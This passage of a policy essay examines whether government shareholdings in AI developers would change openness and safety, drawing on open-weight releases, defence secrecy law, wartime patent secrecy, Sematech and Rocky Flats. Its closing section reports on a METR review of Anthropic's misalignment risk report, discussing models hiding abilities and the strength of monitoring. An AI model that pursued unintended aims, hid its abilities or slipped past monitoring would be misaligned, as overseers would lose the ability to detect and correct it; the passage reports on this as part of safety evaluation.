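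Mistral also did badly in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking, with an F overall and the lowest score of the nine companies. The institute urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework and said the company's leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI. According to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral replied that the ranking was designed for closed models and penalised open-weight ones. It argued that businesses using an open-weight model decide how to deploy it and can build the safety controls they need.

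Mistral has a point about some of the criteria. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, further training that can remove them. That is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But an open-weight developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and publish the results, as easily as a closed developer can. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, and all three ranked above Mistral. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told AFP that the Institute had contacted Mistral many times but that the company never answered its questionnaire.

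Mistral may since have made those controls easier for its customers to build. In August 2026 it released a guard model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026). Guard models usually screen a main model's inputs or answers for harmful content. They help the businesses that deploy the main model, but the public doesn't learn from them how dangerous the main model is.

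### What a state wants from open weights

European governments have a practical reason to want downloadable models. In June 2026 the US government limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said Europe needed its own AI provider because politics could affect access. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it even if the US government changes its rules or the developer goes out of business.

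This motive gives a government reason to want only one of the three kinds of openness. The hospital needs the weights, but it can keep working without knowing what text the model was trained on or how it scored on a test of biological weapons knowledge. A government that invests for independence may therefore press for open weights and care much less about published research or safety results. Mistral's record fits this quite well, since it has released many models but discloses little about how it made them.

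Private companies often release weights for commercial reasons. A developer with the best model can charge a high price for access, while one that is behind may gain more by letting programmers use its model for free and build on it. In 2025 the flagship models of Meta, IBM, DeepSeek and Alibaba had open weights, and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. This division matches the companies' market positions much more closely than their ownership.

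Transparency can also change quickly under the same owner. Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025 among the six companies that researchers have scored in every edition of the transparency index, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 points to 66 over the same period. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency. A government shareholder could raise that priority, but only if it explicitly asked the company to be more transparent.

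### China's stakes and China's steering

China uses special management shares to give state bodies a large say in internet companies. A state body buys about 1% of a company's subsidiary and gets rights such as a board seat. In 2021 state investors took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and could appoint one of its three directors. A state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. These shares work much like golden shares, but their main purpose is control over news and video.

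Alibaba released the weights of its flagship model, Qwen 3, in 2025. ByteDance kept its best Doubao models closed that year but released the weights of some smaller ones. A company with a special management share can evidently follow either policy, and no public evidence suggests that the state's directors made either decision.

Other Chinese developers have state funds as ordinary investors. Funds belonging to Hangzhou, Chengdu and other cities have invested in Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder controlled the company when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Both companies publish their models' weights. Z.ai got slightly better safety grades than DeepSeek and was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, but its overall score was almost identical to Alibaba's. None of the three had published a full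 safety framework.

The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese state doesn't need to own the country's AI developers to steer them. Developers must register their models with regulators. The state can also review their cybersecurity, decide who gets computing power from public data centres, and direct state-owned companies to buy from one developer instead of another. A takeover might drive away the researchers who make a developer valuable. Beijing would probably try tighter licences and direct instructions first, and take formal ownership only if those failed.

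The same tools can promote openness. The agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing power and strengthen open-source collaboration, which gives developers partners and customers for open models. But developers who register a model give information about it to the regulator, not necessarily to the public. This could lead to many open-weight models but very little public information about their safety, which is roughly what the rankings show.

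The safety grades support the argument about steering. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulations rather than safety leadership by the companies. This is weak evidence about open weights, though, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had commercial reasons to release theirs, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is following official guidance or would have done the same anyway.

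American restrictions have given Chinese developers another reason to stay open. The Cairo Review predicts that episodes like the one over Fable 5 will make foreign governments and businesses more interested in Chinese open-weight models, because Washington can't withdraw them. Beijing may support openness only as long as it brings that advantage. If a Chinese company took the lead, or built a model that officials considered dangerous, the state could use the same tools to keep the company's weights private.

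### When the state owns the closed companies

A government with shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose money if free models took those companies' customers. A dispute in July 2026, the month OpenAI's 5% offer became public, shows how that financial interest could affect policy.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies were warning officials about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that these models are harder to keep safe because developers lose control of them after release. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Amodei and Sacks could both be right, because the danger could be real and warning about it could still help companies that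 sell closed models.

The other complaint was about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency considered Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, and that officials would look into them in the coming weeks. But the administration was still working out what those standards should be.

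Bessent also wanted to put any government stakes in AI companies into children's investment accounts. Under that plan, a decision to restrict Chinese open models could raise the value of millions of accounts that his department had helped to set up. He might make the same decision for good security reasons, but the public would have trouble telling whether security or the accounts had motivated him.

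A government's financial incentive to ban foreign open-weight models depends on the size of its stake in closed developers. Suppose a ban made American businesses pay closed developers an extra $10 billion a year, $4 billion of it profit. With corporate tax at 21%, the businesses would pay $2.1 billion less tax because of their higher costs, while the developers would pay about $0.8 billion more. The Treasury would lose about $1.3 billion a year, ignoring any tax from the developers' suppliers.

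A 5% stake would entitle the government to only about $160 million of the developers' extra profit after tax, so the ban would still cost it money. A 50% stake would entitle it to about $1.6 billion, enough to cover the ban's cost. The result also depends on the developers' profit margin. If they kept the whole $10 billion as profit, the two tax effects would cancel out and the government would gain with a stake of any size. Officials might be more tempted than they would be by these sums alone, because the share price would rise at once while the lost tax would be spread over thousands of businesses.

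Abu Dhabi's behaviour is some evidence against this worry. The emirate kept releasing Falcon models after MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, even though Falcon could draw users away from OpenAI. But Falcon takes very little business from OpenAI, and Abu Dhabi doesn't regulate the American market. The US government does, and it would lose much more to strong open competitors.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, and OpenAI's did not. A government that owned shares in both companies would have no obvious financial reason to prefer either version. It would have a financial reason to support both companies against open-weight rivals, and that is where the public would most need it to be neutral.

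OpenAI wanted a national framework under which the government could test new models quickly and manage the risks, but it did not ask for a ban. It has released an open-weight model of its own, and a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". The company didn't explain how the framework would apply to a model that anyone can download.

Supporters of open models reply that the lack of central control is the point, because no single company can decide who uses a model or how. Businesses can avoid depending on one supplier. Researchers can inspect and modify an open-weight model, which closed developers rarely allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Advocates also fear that a rule against distillation would harm developers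 who had never copied anyone, if officials suspected every strong open model of being distilled.

This reply is convincing for most of today's open models, which are useful to safety researchers as well as businesses. It is weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, since one careless release would make it permanently available to everyone. A government worried about such attacks would test open and closed models for the same abilities and restrict any that failed. If it restricted open models without testing them while owning shares in their closed competitors, people would have good reason to suspect it was protecting its investment.

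## What does defence research show about secrecy and sharing?

Since the Second World War the US government has decided what some researchers may publish, usually without owning any part of the companies they worked for. It got this power by paying for research, running the patent system and passing special laws on nuclear weapons. Defence research is therefore good evidence of what a government wants to keep secret, but weaker evidence of how it behaves as a shareholder.

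| Rule | What triggers it | Does it reach work a company pays for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | The government owns, controls or commissions the information | Normally no |
| Restricted data | The subject is nuclear weapons or their materials | Yes |
| Export controls | Controlled technology goes to a foreign country or person | Yes |
| Patent secrecy order | A patent application could harm national security | Yes, under a stricter test |
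| Defence publication review | A contract requires it | Only work under that contract |
| Directive 189, which limits secrecy | Federal money pays for fundamental research | No |

### Classification and restricted data

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), the US presidential order under which officials classify most government secrets, allows them to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and must leave the information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. They can't classify information to restrain competition or spare an agency embarrassment.

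An AI developer's own research normally falls outside this order. A 5% stake in OpenAI would hardly change that, because a small shareholder neither owns nor controls the company's research. If the government had half the votes and several directors, as the Sanders bill proposes, officials could argue that it controlled the research. The order doesn't define control, so that argument might succeed.

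Nuclear secrets follow a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 created a category, restricted data, that covers the design and use of nuclear weapons, the production of their uranium and plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. The rule depends only on the subject of the information, so it can apply to a physicist working at home with no government money. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information of this kind counts as secret until a Department of Energy official has reviewed it, and lawyers call it "born secret".

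Under the same regulations, however, officials presume that basic science, including mathematics and physics, is unclassified. When someone produces nuclear information without a government contract, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify it, and the department must announce the decision.

In June 2001, the US Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, according to the department's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called it the first such case in over twenty years and noted that critics had attacked the power to classify privately held information as unconstitutional. Department officials later recalled at least two other cases, including laser-fusion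 work by a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. Secrecy News also reports that in 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to report as soon as a process worked.

AI research has no equivalent of restricted data. If Congress created one, it would bind OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not the government owned any of their shares. Export controls already apply regardless of ownership. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to restrict some AI research, cites the arms-export rules that held back private use of encryption until 1996. It also cites the rule on "deemed exports", which requires an American company to get a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreigner. An AI developer could therefore need a licence to share such technology with its own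 foreign researchers.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government place a patent application under a secrecy order. While the order is in force, the inventor gets no patent and can't tell anyone about the invention. In peacetime, officials must renew the order every year to keep it in force. Anyone who breaks it risks a fine, prison and losing the right to a patent.

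Government ownership of an invention makes a secrecy order easier to impose. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the government has a "property interest" in an invention, the agency concerned only has to believe that publication might harm national security. For other inventions, the patent commissioner has to suspect harm and show the application to the defence agencies, and one of them has to conclude that publication would cause harm. Shares in a company probably don't count as a property interest in its inventions, since the company owns those, but a research contract that gives the government rights to the results could well count.

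Most secrecy orders cover work that the government paid for, so, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) notes, the government is largely restricting its own disclosures. *Invention Secrecy Activity* (Aftergood) lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The government had issued 674 new orders over the previous five years, only 76 of them to private inventors.

Private inventors have few ways to fight a secrecy order. They can appeal to the commerce secretary, but they may not know why officials chose their application. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, reports that the list of sensitive subjects is secret and that the last readable version, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can claim compensation, but a congressional report in 1980 found that right "more illusory than real". Nestor argues that the orders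 may violate the First Amendment because they ban speech in advance, and that inventors find it very hard to get a court to consider this.

Secrecy orders would be a weak tool against an AI developer. They apply only to inventions in patent applications, and a developer can keep a new training method as a trade secret instead of applying. A researcher can also publish before applying, because American law gives inventors up to a year after publication to file, and a secrecy order issued after publication protects very little.

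### Defence contracts and Directive 189

Researchers with defence funding are more likely to have secrecy terms in their contracts. A common clause bars the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the work without written approval from the Pentagon's contracting officer. The Pentagon can therefore review papers about the work without owning shares in the company. The clause doesn't cover the company's other research.

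President Reagan limited such restrictions in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology from universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that much technology had leaked, but that open scientific communication had contributed little. Reagan therefore told agencies to leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that wants secrecy must classify the work, and must consider whether to do so before it awards the money.

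The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary research. OpenAI's work on its next model is proprietary, so the directive wouldn't protect a paper about that work. The directive would protect a university group that studied AI safety with a Pentagon grant, although the group might need OpenAI's permission to examine the model.

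Even for universities, the protection has been incomplete. The directive exempts restrictions in other laws, including the export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole soon after Reagan signed the directive. Officials also gradually returned to informal limits. In 2008 the Pentagon told its agencies to stop restricting unclassified fundamental research, after complaints that such limits had multiplied since the September 2001 attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. The Pentagon issued almost the same instruction two years later (Federation of American Scientists, 2010).

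### What wartime secrecy cost

The best measurements of how secrecy affects research come from the Second World War, when the Patent Office placed about 11,200 patent applications, or roughly one in 25, under secrecy orders. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied what happened to the companies and their inventions. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other technologies. Patent examiners referred applications to four agencies for review. Any one agency could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, and an official wrote at the time that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". The government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

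Gross identified 6,353 patents that had been under secrecy orders, left out those of the Manhattan Project, and compared the rest with 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but not sealed. Officials tended to seal the more important inventions, which would distort a simple comparison of the two groups, so Gross relied mainly on differences in how long the secrecy lasted. An application from 1940 could stay sealed for five years, while one from mid-1945 came out within months. If long secrecy did harm, sealed patents filed earlier should have done worse than those filed later, and the unsealed patents should show no such pattern.

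**Later invention.** Companies moved away from fields in which they had received many secrecy orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. If officials sealed 75% of company A's wartime patent applications in a field and 25% of company B's, Gross estimates that A's chance of patenting in that field in the late 1940s would fall about 14 percentage points more than B's. For small companies, the difference would be more than 30 points.

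Other inventors also built less on work that had stayed secret for a long time. Among companies without wartime research contracts, a sealed patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than one from 1940, which had been secret for longer. This difference is adjusted for field and date. Patents that officials had reviewed but not sealed showed no such trend. The gap came mostly from inventions made three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

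To study commercial use, Gross looked for new chemical terms from patents in the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company and the one with the most secrecy orders. About 10% of the new terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of those from sealed patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The catalogues cover only one company, and a competitor may have sold something similar in the meantime.

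The study has other limits. Patents didn't list citations until 1947, so the earliest follow-on work is missing from the data. A company that stopped patenting may have kept inventing in secret, though Gross doubts this because the effect was strongest in small companies, which rely less on trade secrets. The effect on American invention as a whole is unclear, since the fields where secrecy was heaviest grew quickly both before and after the war.

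Gross found no loss of citations for companies with wartime research contracts. These companies had a government customer and could ask permission to show a sealed invention to military suppliers. A partly state-owned AI developer might have the same advantages. If the government restricted research across the industry, small developers without government contracts would probably suffer most, as small companies did in the 1940s.

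### Sematech

Government money can also get competitors to share. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers that were losing market share to Japanese firms founded Sematech, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The Pentagon paid about $100 million a year through its research agency, DARPA, and the companies paid roughly the same. DARPA supervised the public money, but the companies ran the consortium and the government took no shares in them.

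The members sent engineers to Austin to work together on chipmaking machines and methods. Each company kept its chip designs from the others, along with the manufacturing techniques that gave it an edge. Foreign-owned chipmakers could not join.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) used company accounts to test two explanations of what Sematech did. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, each company had been neglecting research that would also help its rivals, and the consortium obliged them all to do more of it, so members' total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the companies had been duplicating one another's work and could now do it together, so total spending should fall. For example, if fourteen companies had each spent $10 million testing the same machine, testing it once together would save $130 million.

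Spending fell by roughly $300 million a year, which supports the sharing hypothesis. In an earlier version of the paper, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow treat only the commitment hypothesis as a reason for a subsidy. Companies that save money by cooperating can pay for the cooperation themselves, and Sematech continued after its federal funding ended in 1996. However, *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment published by the National Academies, describes the effect on spending as small and only marginally significant.

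Lower spending also doesn't mean that Sematech failed, since the chipmakers may have got better machines for less money. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 1992 that a consortium like Sematech could improve an industry's technological position.

AI developers could save money on safety in the same way. Several now pay to build similar tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one shared test would cost less. But duplication is more useful in safety testing than in testing chip machines, because separate teams may notice different dangers. If every developer used the same test, they would all miss any danger it failed to detect.

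### The case for secrecy

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government required it. In the years before the Second World War, Leo Szilard and other scientists in America held back results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts. *Security Classification of Information* calls these restrictions extraordinary for academic scientists, who were used to sharing their results freely.

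One result that scientists in the United States withheld was that very pure graphite could slow neutrons enough to run a reactor. German scientists had tested impure graphite and decided that it wouldn't work, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce, for the rest of the war. An American paper reporting the result could have exposed their mistake. The German bomb project had many other problems, so nobody can say how much the mistake mattered, but it is a clear case of an enemy staying wrong because one measurement went unpublished.

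Wartime secrecy orders on patents also kept information out of public view. Gross tracked how often new technical words from the titles of sealed patents appeared in other patents and in millions of scanned books. Use of these words jumped in 1945, when officials began lifting the orders in large numbers.

Public texts don't show what spies learned, though. Soviet agents stole the Manhattan Project's bomb design despite the strictest secrecy of the war. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the US was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI company that stops publishing on a subject could likewise alert foreign rivals, and it would still need guarded computers and carefully vetted staff to prevent theft. Government agencies have long experience of both, so a state shareholder could help.

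Secrecy works best for knowledge that is dangerous, hard to rediscover and still known to few people. The graphite measurement met all three conditions for a while. Many AI methods don't, because several companies work on the same problems and staff move between them. The weights of a trained model come closer to meeting the conditions, since a rival without them would have to spend heavily to train its own model.

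### What a co-owner would close and what it would share

A state co-owner would have the strongest reasons to keep research secret when a foreign rival could use it immediately, such as model weights, methods that make training much cheaper, and techniques for finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's private shareholders would usually agree. The leading closed developers already keep most of this secret, so state co-ownership would change little at those companies. It would make more difference at a company that still releases its weights, or in research groups that still publish their methods.

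The government would have reason to share tests for dangerous abilities, ways of protecting models from theft, and reports of accidents and near misses. An accident at one developer could hurt the public. It could also lower the value of the government's stakes in other developers, if it had any. Sematech's example suggests that members would share this information with each other, but that universities, start-ups and foreign developers might see none of it.

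Safety research that also helps attackers, such as a paper on how to get round a model's safeguards, is the hardest to sort into secret and open. The nuclear regulations forbid officials to classify information "bearing solely on" public or worker health and safety, and Congress could write a similar rule for AI. But the word "solely" would leave much of the most useful safety research open to classification, because a description of a model's weakness nearly always shows how to exploit it. A developer could immediately disclose that a flaw exists and how serious it is, and withhold the method for exploiting it until others had fixed it.

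A government that owned part of a developer might be able to stop a paper by asking privately, without using the formal rules. It would then not have to describe the damage that publication might do, renew the decision after a year or pay compensation. When the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, it had to announce the decision in the Federal Register. If an AI company dropped a paper at the government's request, the public would probably never know the paper existed.

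## Does state ownership make dangerous technology safer?

State ownership does not reliably make dangerous work safer. Publicly owned power plants and water utilities in the United States break environmental law slightly more often than private ones, but English health regions that spent more on private companies had more avoidable deaths. These comparisons are between fully public and private organisations, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of a government owning 5% of OpenAI. Safety seems to depend more on whether outsiders can see an organisation's problems and act on them than on who owns it.

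### Public owners and environmental law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared American facilities that do similar work under public and private owners. For the Clean Air Act, it used records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, about one in eight of them government-owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities, 89% of them government-owned. The study adjusted for each facility's size, state and earlier violations, and for the income and ethnic make-up of the area.

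| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule | 9% more often |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | 20% more often |
| Unsafe or badly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Failing to test water or report the results | 29% more violations |
| Fines after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely |
| Other penalties | No clear difference |

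These percentages make the gaps look bigger than they are. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking a clean-air rule, and public ownership raised that risk by roughly one percentage point. A public water utility committed about one extra health violation every 50 years and one extra testing or reporting violation every five or six.

The testing and reporting violations are the most relevant to AI. Konisky and Teodoro think these violations reflect management better than health violations do, because dirty source water can cause a health violation under any owner. Managers largely control whether staff take the samples and publish the results.

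Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gaps to politics. A city utility that wants a new water filter has to persuade elected officials to pay for it, while a private company can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Regulators also have less power over a public body, because a fine comes out of public money and nobody can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply. Public bodies can also ask politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

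These results warrant caution. When Konisky and Teodoro added other kinds of facility to the clean-air comparison, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically clear. Wallsten and Kosec's earlier study of water systems concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results broadly agree with theirs. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Most of the public owners were local governments. Only 61 of the water utilities were public-private partnerships, and Konisky and Teodoro counted them as public, so their study can't show the effect of mixed ownership.

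A partly state-owned AI company would have less trouble paying for safety than a city does, because it could raise money from private investors. Regulators might still be lenient with it, but more likely to protect a political project than to protect public money. If they fined OpenAI $1 billion, the Treasury would collect the whole fine, while a 5% government stake would lose about $50 million in value. Even with a 50% stake, the government would gain $500 million overall.

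### Where public ownership did better

Oxford researchers Goodair and Reeves (2022) found the opposite pattern in English health care, where regional health bodies could buy treatment from public hospitals or private companies. In *Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates in England*, they followed 173 of these bodies from 2013 to 2020 and counted deaths that good and timely treatment should have prevented.

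When a region moved one more percentage point of its spending to for-profit companies, its rate of treatable deaths rose by about 0.38% the following year. Goodair and Reeves linked the growth in outsourcing to 557 extra deaths over the period (plausible range 153 to 961). They compared each region with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between regions, such as poverty. But a region might have outsourced more because its public hospitals were getting worse, and its death rate might have risen anyway. They also couldn't tell whether private companies gave worse care or outsourcing weakened the public hospitals.

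The evidence from prisons, the example Hart and colleagues used in their theory of unseen quality, is similar. In 2016 the US Justice Department's inspector general compared 14 privately run federal prisons with 14 government-run ones. The private prisons had more safety and security incidents per inmate in six of the eight categories. For example, their staff confiscated eight times as many smuggled mobile phones. The government-run prisons did worse on failed drug tests and sexual misconduct. The private prisons held mostly foreign citizens, so differences between the inmates may explain part of the gap.

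Both findings are consistent with that theory, but the public hospitals and prisons had no private shareholders, whereas a partly state-owned OpenAI would still have investors who wanted it to make money.

### Profit and reactor safety

Profit can also make a company more careful. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studied what happened when electricity companies sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors. Nearly all the sellers were private companies too, so the study tests profit incentives rather than state ownership. State regulators had set the sellers' prices, while the buyers earned the wholesale market price.

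Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes in safety records at the sold reactors with changes at reactors that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales while the sold reactors produced more electricity. A shorter account, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

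The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut. A company with regulated prices could often recover much of that loss from its customers, but the new owners had to bear it themselves. This gave them a strong reason to avoid the faults and accidents that force a shutdown.

An AI company has this incentive only if a dangerous model costs it money quickly. A reactor with a serious fault usually has to shut down, but an AI company keeps earning from a model with a hidden flaw until someone finds the flaw. The temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 gave developers a commercial reason to test their safeguards better, but that incentive came from the government's power to restrict access and would have been the same if the government had owned shares.

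### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The state owned the site and paid a private company to run it, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). Dow Chemical was the first operator, and Rockwell International took over in 1975. The Atomic Energy Commission originally owned the plant, and the Department of Energy owned it from 1977.

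The Department of Energy wanted weapons, and by the 1980s no other American factory was making the cores in quantity, so closing the plant for repairs would have held up the production of new warheads. The department paid Rockwell performance bonuses that depended partly on safety. Safety apparently didn't count enough, since in 1989 the energy secretary, James Watkins, ordered that at least 51% of such bonuses depend on safety, health and the environment.

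Atomic secrecy law kept most of the plant's work hidden from its neighbours. When a fire released plutonium in 1957, officials did not tell them. After another large fire in 1969, independent scientists tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission then explained that most of it had come from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years. The public learned about the leak only because the scientists had taken their own samples.

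**Self-regulation.** The Department of Energy wrote the nuclear safety rules for Rocky Flats and judged whether Rockwell followed them. It also argued that the federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a court rejected that argument in 1984. Even then, the Environmental Protection Agency could not sue another federal department, and states could not fine the department under that law until Congress changed it in 1992.

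These conditions made one another worse. The officials who knew about the plant's problems also needed its output, and secrecy protected them from people who might have objected. In 1986 an internal department memo described some of the plant's waste facilities as plainly illegal, but the plant kept running.

Owning the plant did not ensure that the Department of Energy knew what was happening there. Rockwell mixed waste sludge with cement to make large blocks called "pondcrete", and by October 1986 it had found that many of them had not hardened. The department had its own office at the plant. But according to the Supreme Court's account in *Rockwell International v. United States* (2007), it did not learn of the problem until May 1988, 19 months later, when some of the blocks began to leak.

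On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats. The FBI had arranged a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat to get in without alerting the managers. In 1992, Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, including illegal waste storage and water pollution, and paid an $18.5 million fine. The plea did not cover the most dramatic allegation, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night. The fine was a record for hazardous-waste crimes but smaller than the bonuses the government had paid Rockwell for running the plant. The cleanup took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion, mostly in public money.

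Members of the grand jury wanted to charge individual managers and officials, but prosecutors refused. A House subcommittee criticised the plea deal and reported that the prosecutors partly blamed the Department of Energy's culture. A contractor is harder to punish when its government owner knew about some of the violations and let them continue. The same problem could arise at an AI company if a government director had approved the decision that caused an accident.

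Rocky Flats was much more dependent on the government than OpenAI would be with a 5% state stake. The government owned the whole site, bought everything it made and kept its work secret. Rockwell, which ran the plant for a fee, was a private company, so the case is also partly evidence against private operators. The case is a closer warning for an AI developer that works mostly on secret military contracts and answers to the same department for its safety. Government agencies with no responsibility for making weapons eventually exposed the crimes at Rocky Flats.

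### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress had already dealt with a similar conflict in civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to make sure they were safe. This gave the commission a stake in the industry's success whether or not it owned any reactors.

The US Atomic Energy Commission damaged its credibility by the way it handled safety research. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people, but the commission did not release the estimate until 1973. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of its experts said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as planned, and that their superiors had discouraged them from raising these doubts.

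By then the commission also had many more opponents. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how environmental groups campaigned against nuclear power, consumer advocates challenged its costs, and local politicians built careers on opposing new plants.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors, while research and promotion went to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was one motive for the change, but after the oil crisis of 1973, President Nixon and Congress also wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy.

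The split did not end the problem. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission found that the new regulator was still influenced by the old habit of promoting nuclear power. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. The weapons plants had also stayed with the agency that needed their output, so the Department of Energy was still judging its own safety at Rocky Flats in the 1980s.

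In 1974, Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its development, which the Atomic Energy Commission had handled together. The US government would have a similar separation if one part owned shares in Anthropic and another tested its models. But both parts would still answer to the same president, who might want the shares to rise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is better protected from that kind of pressure because its members serve fixed terms and no more than three of the five can belong to one party.

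### What outsiders can learn about AI safety now

Checking the safety of an AI model is much harder than checking a river for plutonium. The best recent example is a review by METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI abilities. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that its tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from any that the tests missed.

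Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

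They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a light review. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic has since promised better access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that from October six METR staff could use nearly the same internal systems as the company's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publishing METR's risk analysis.

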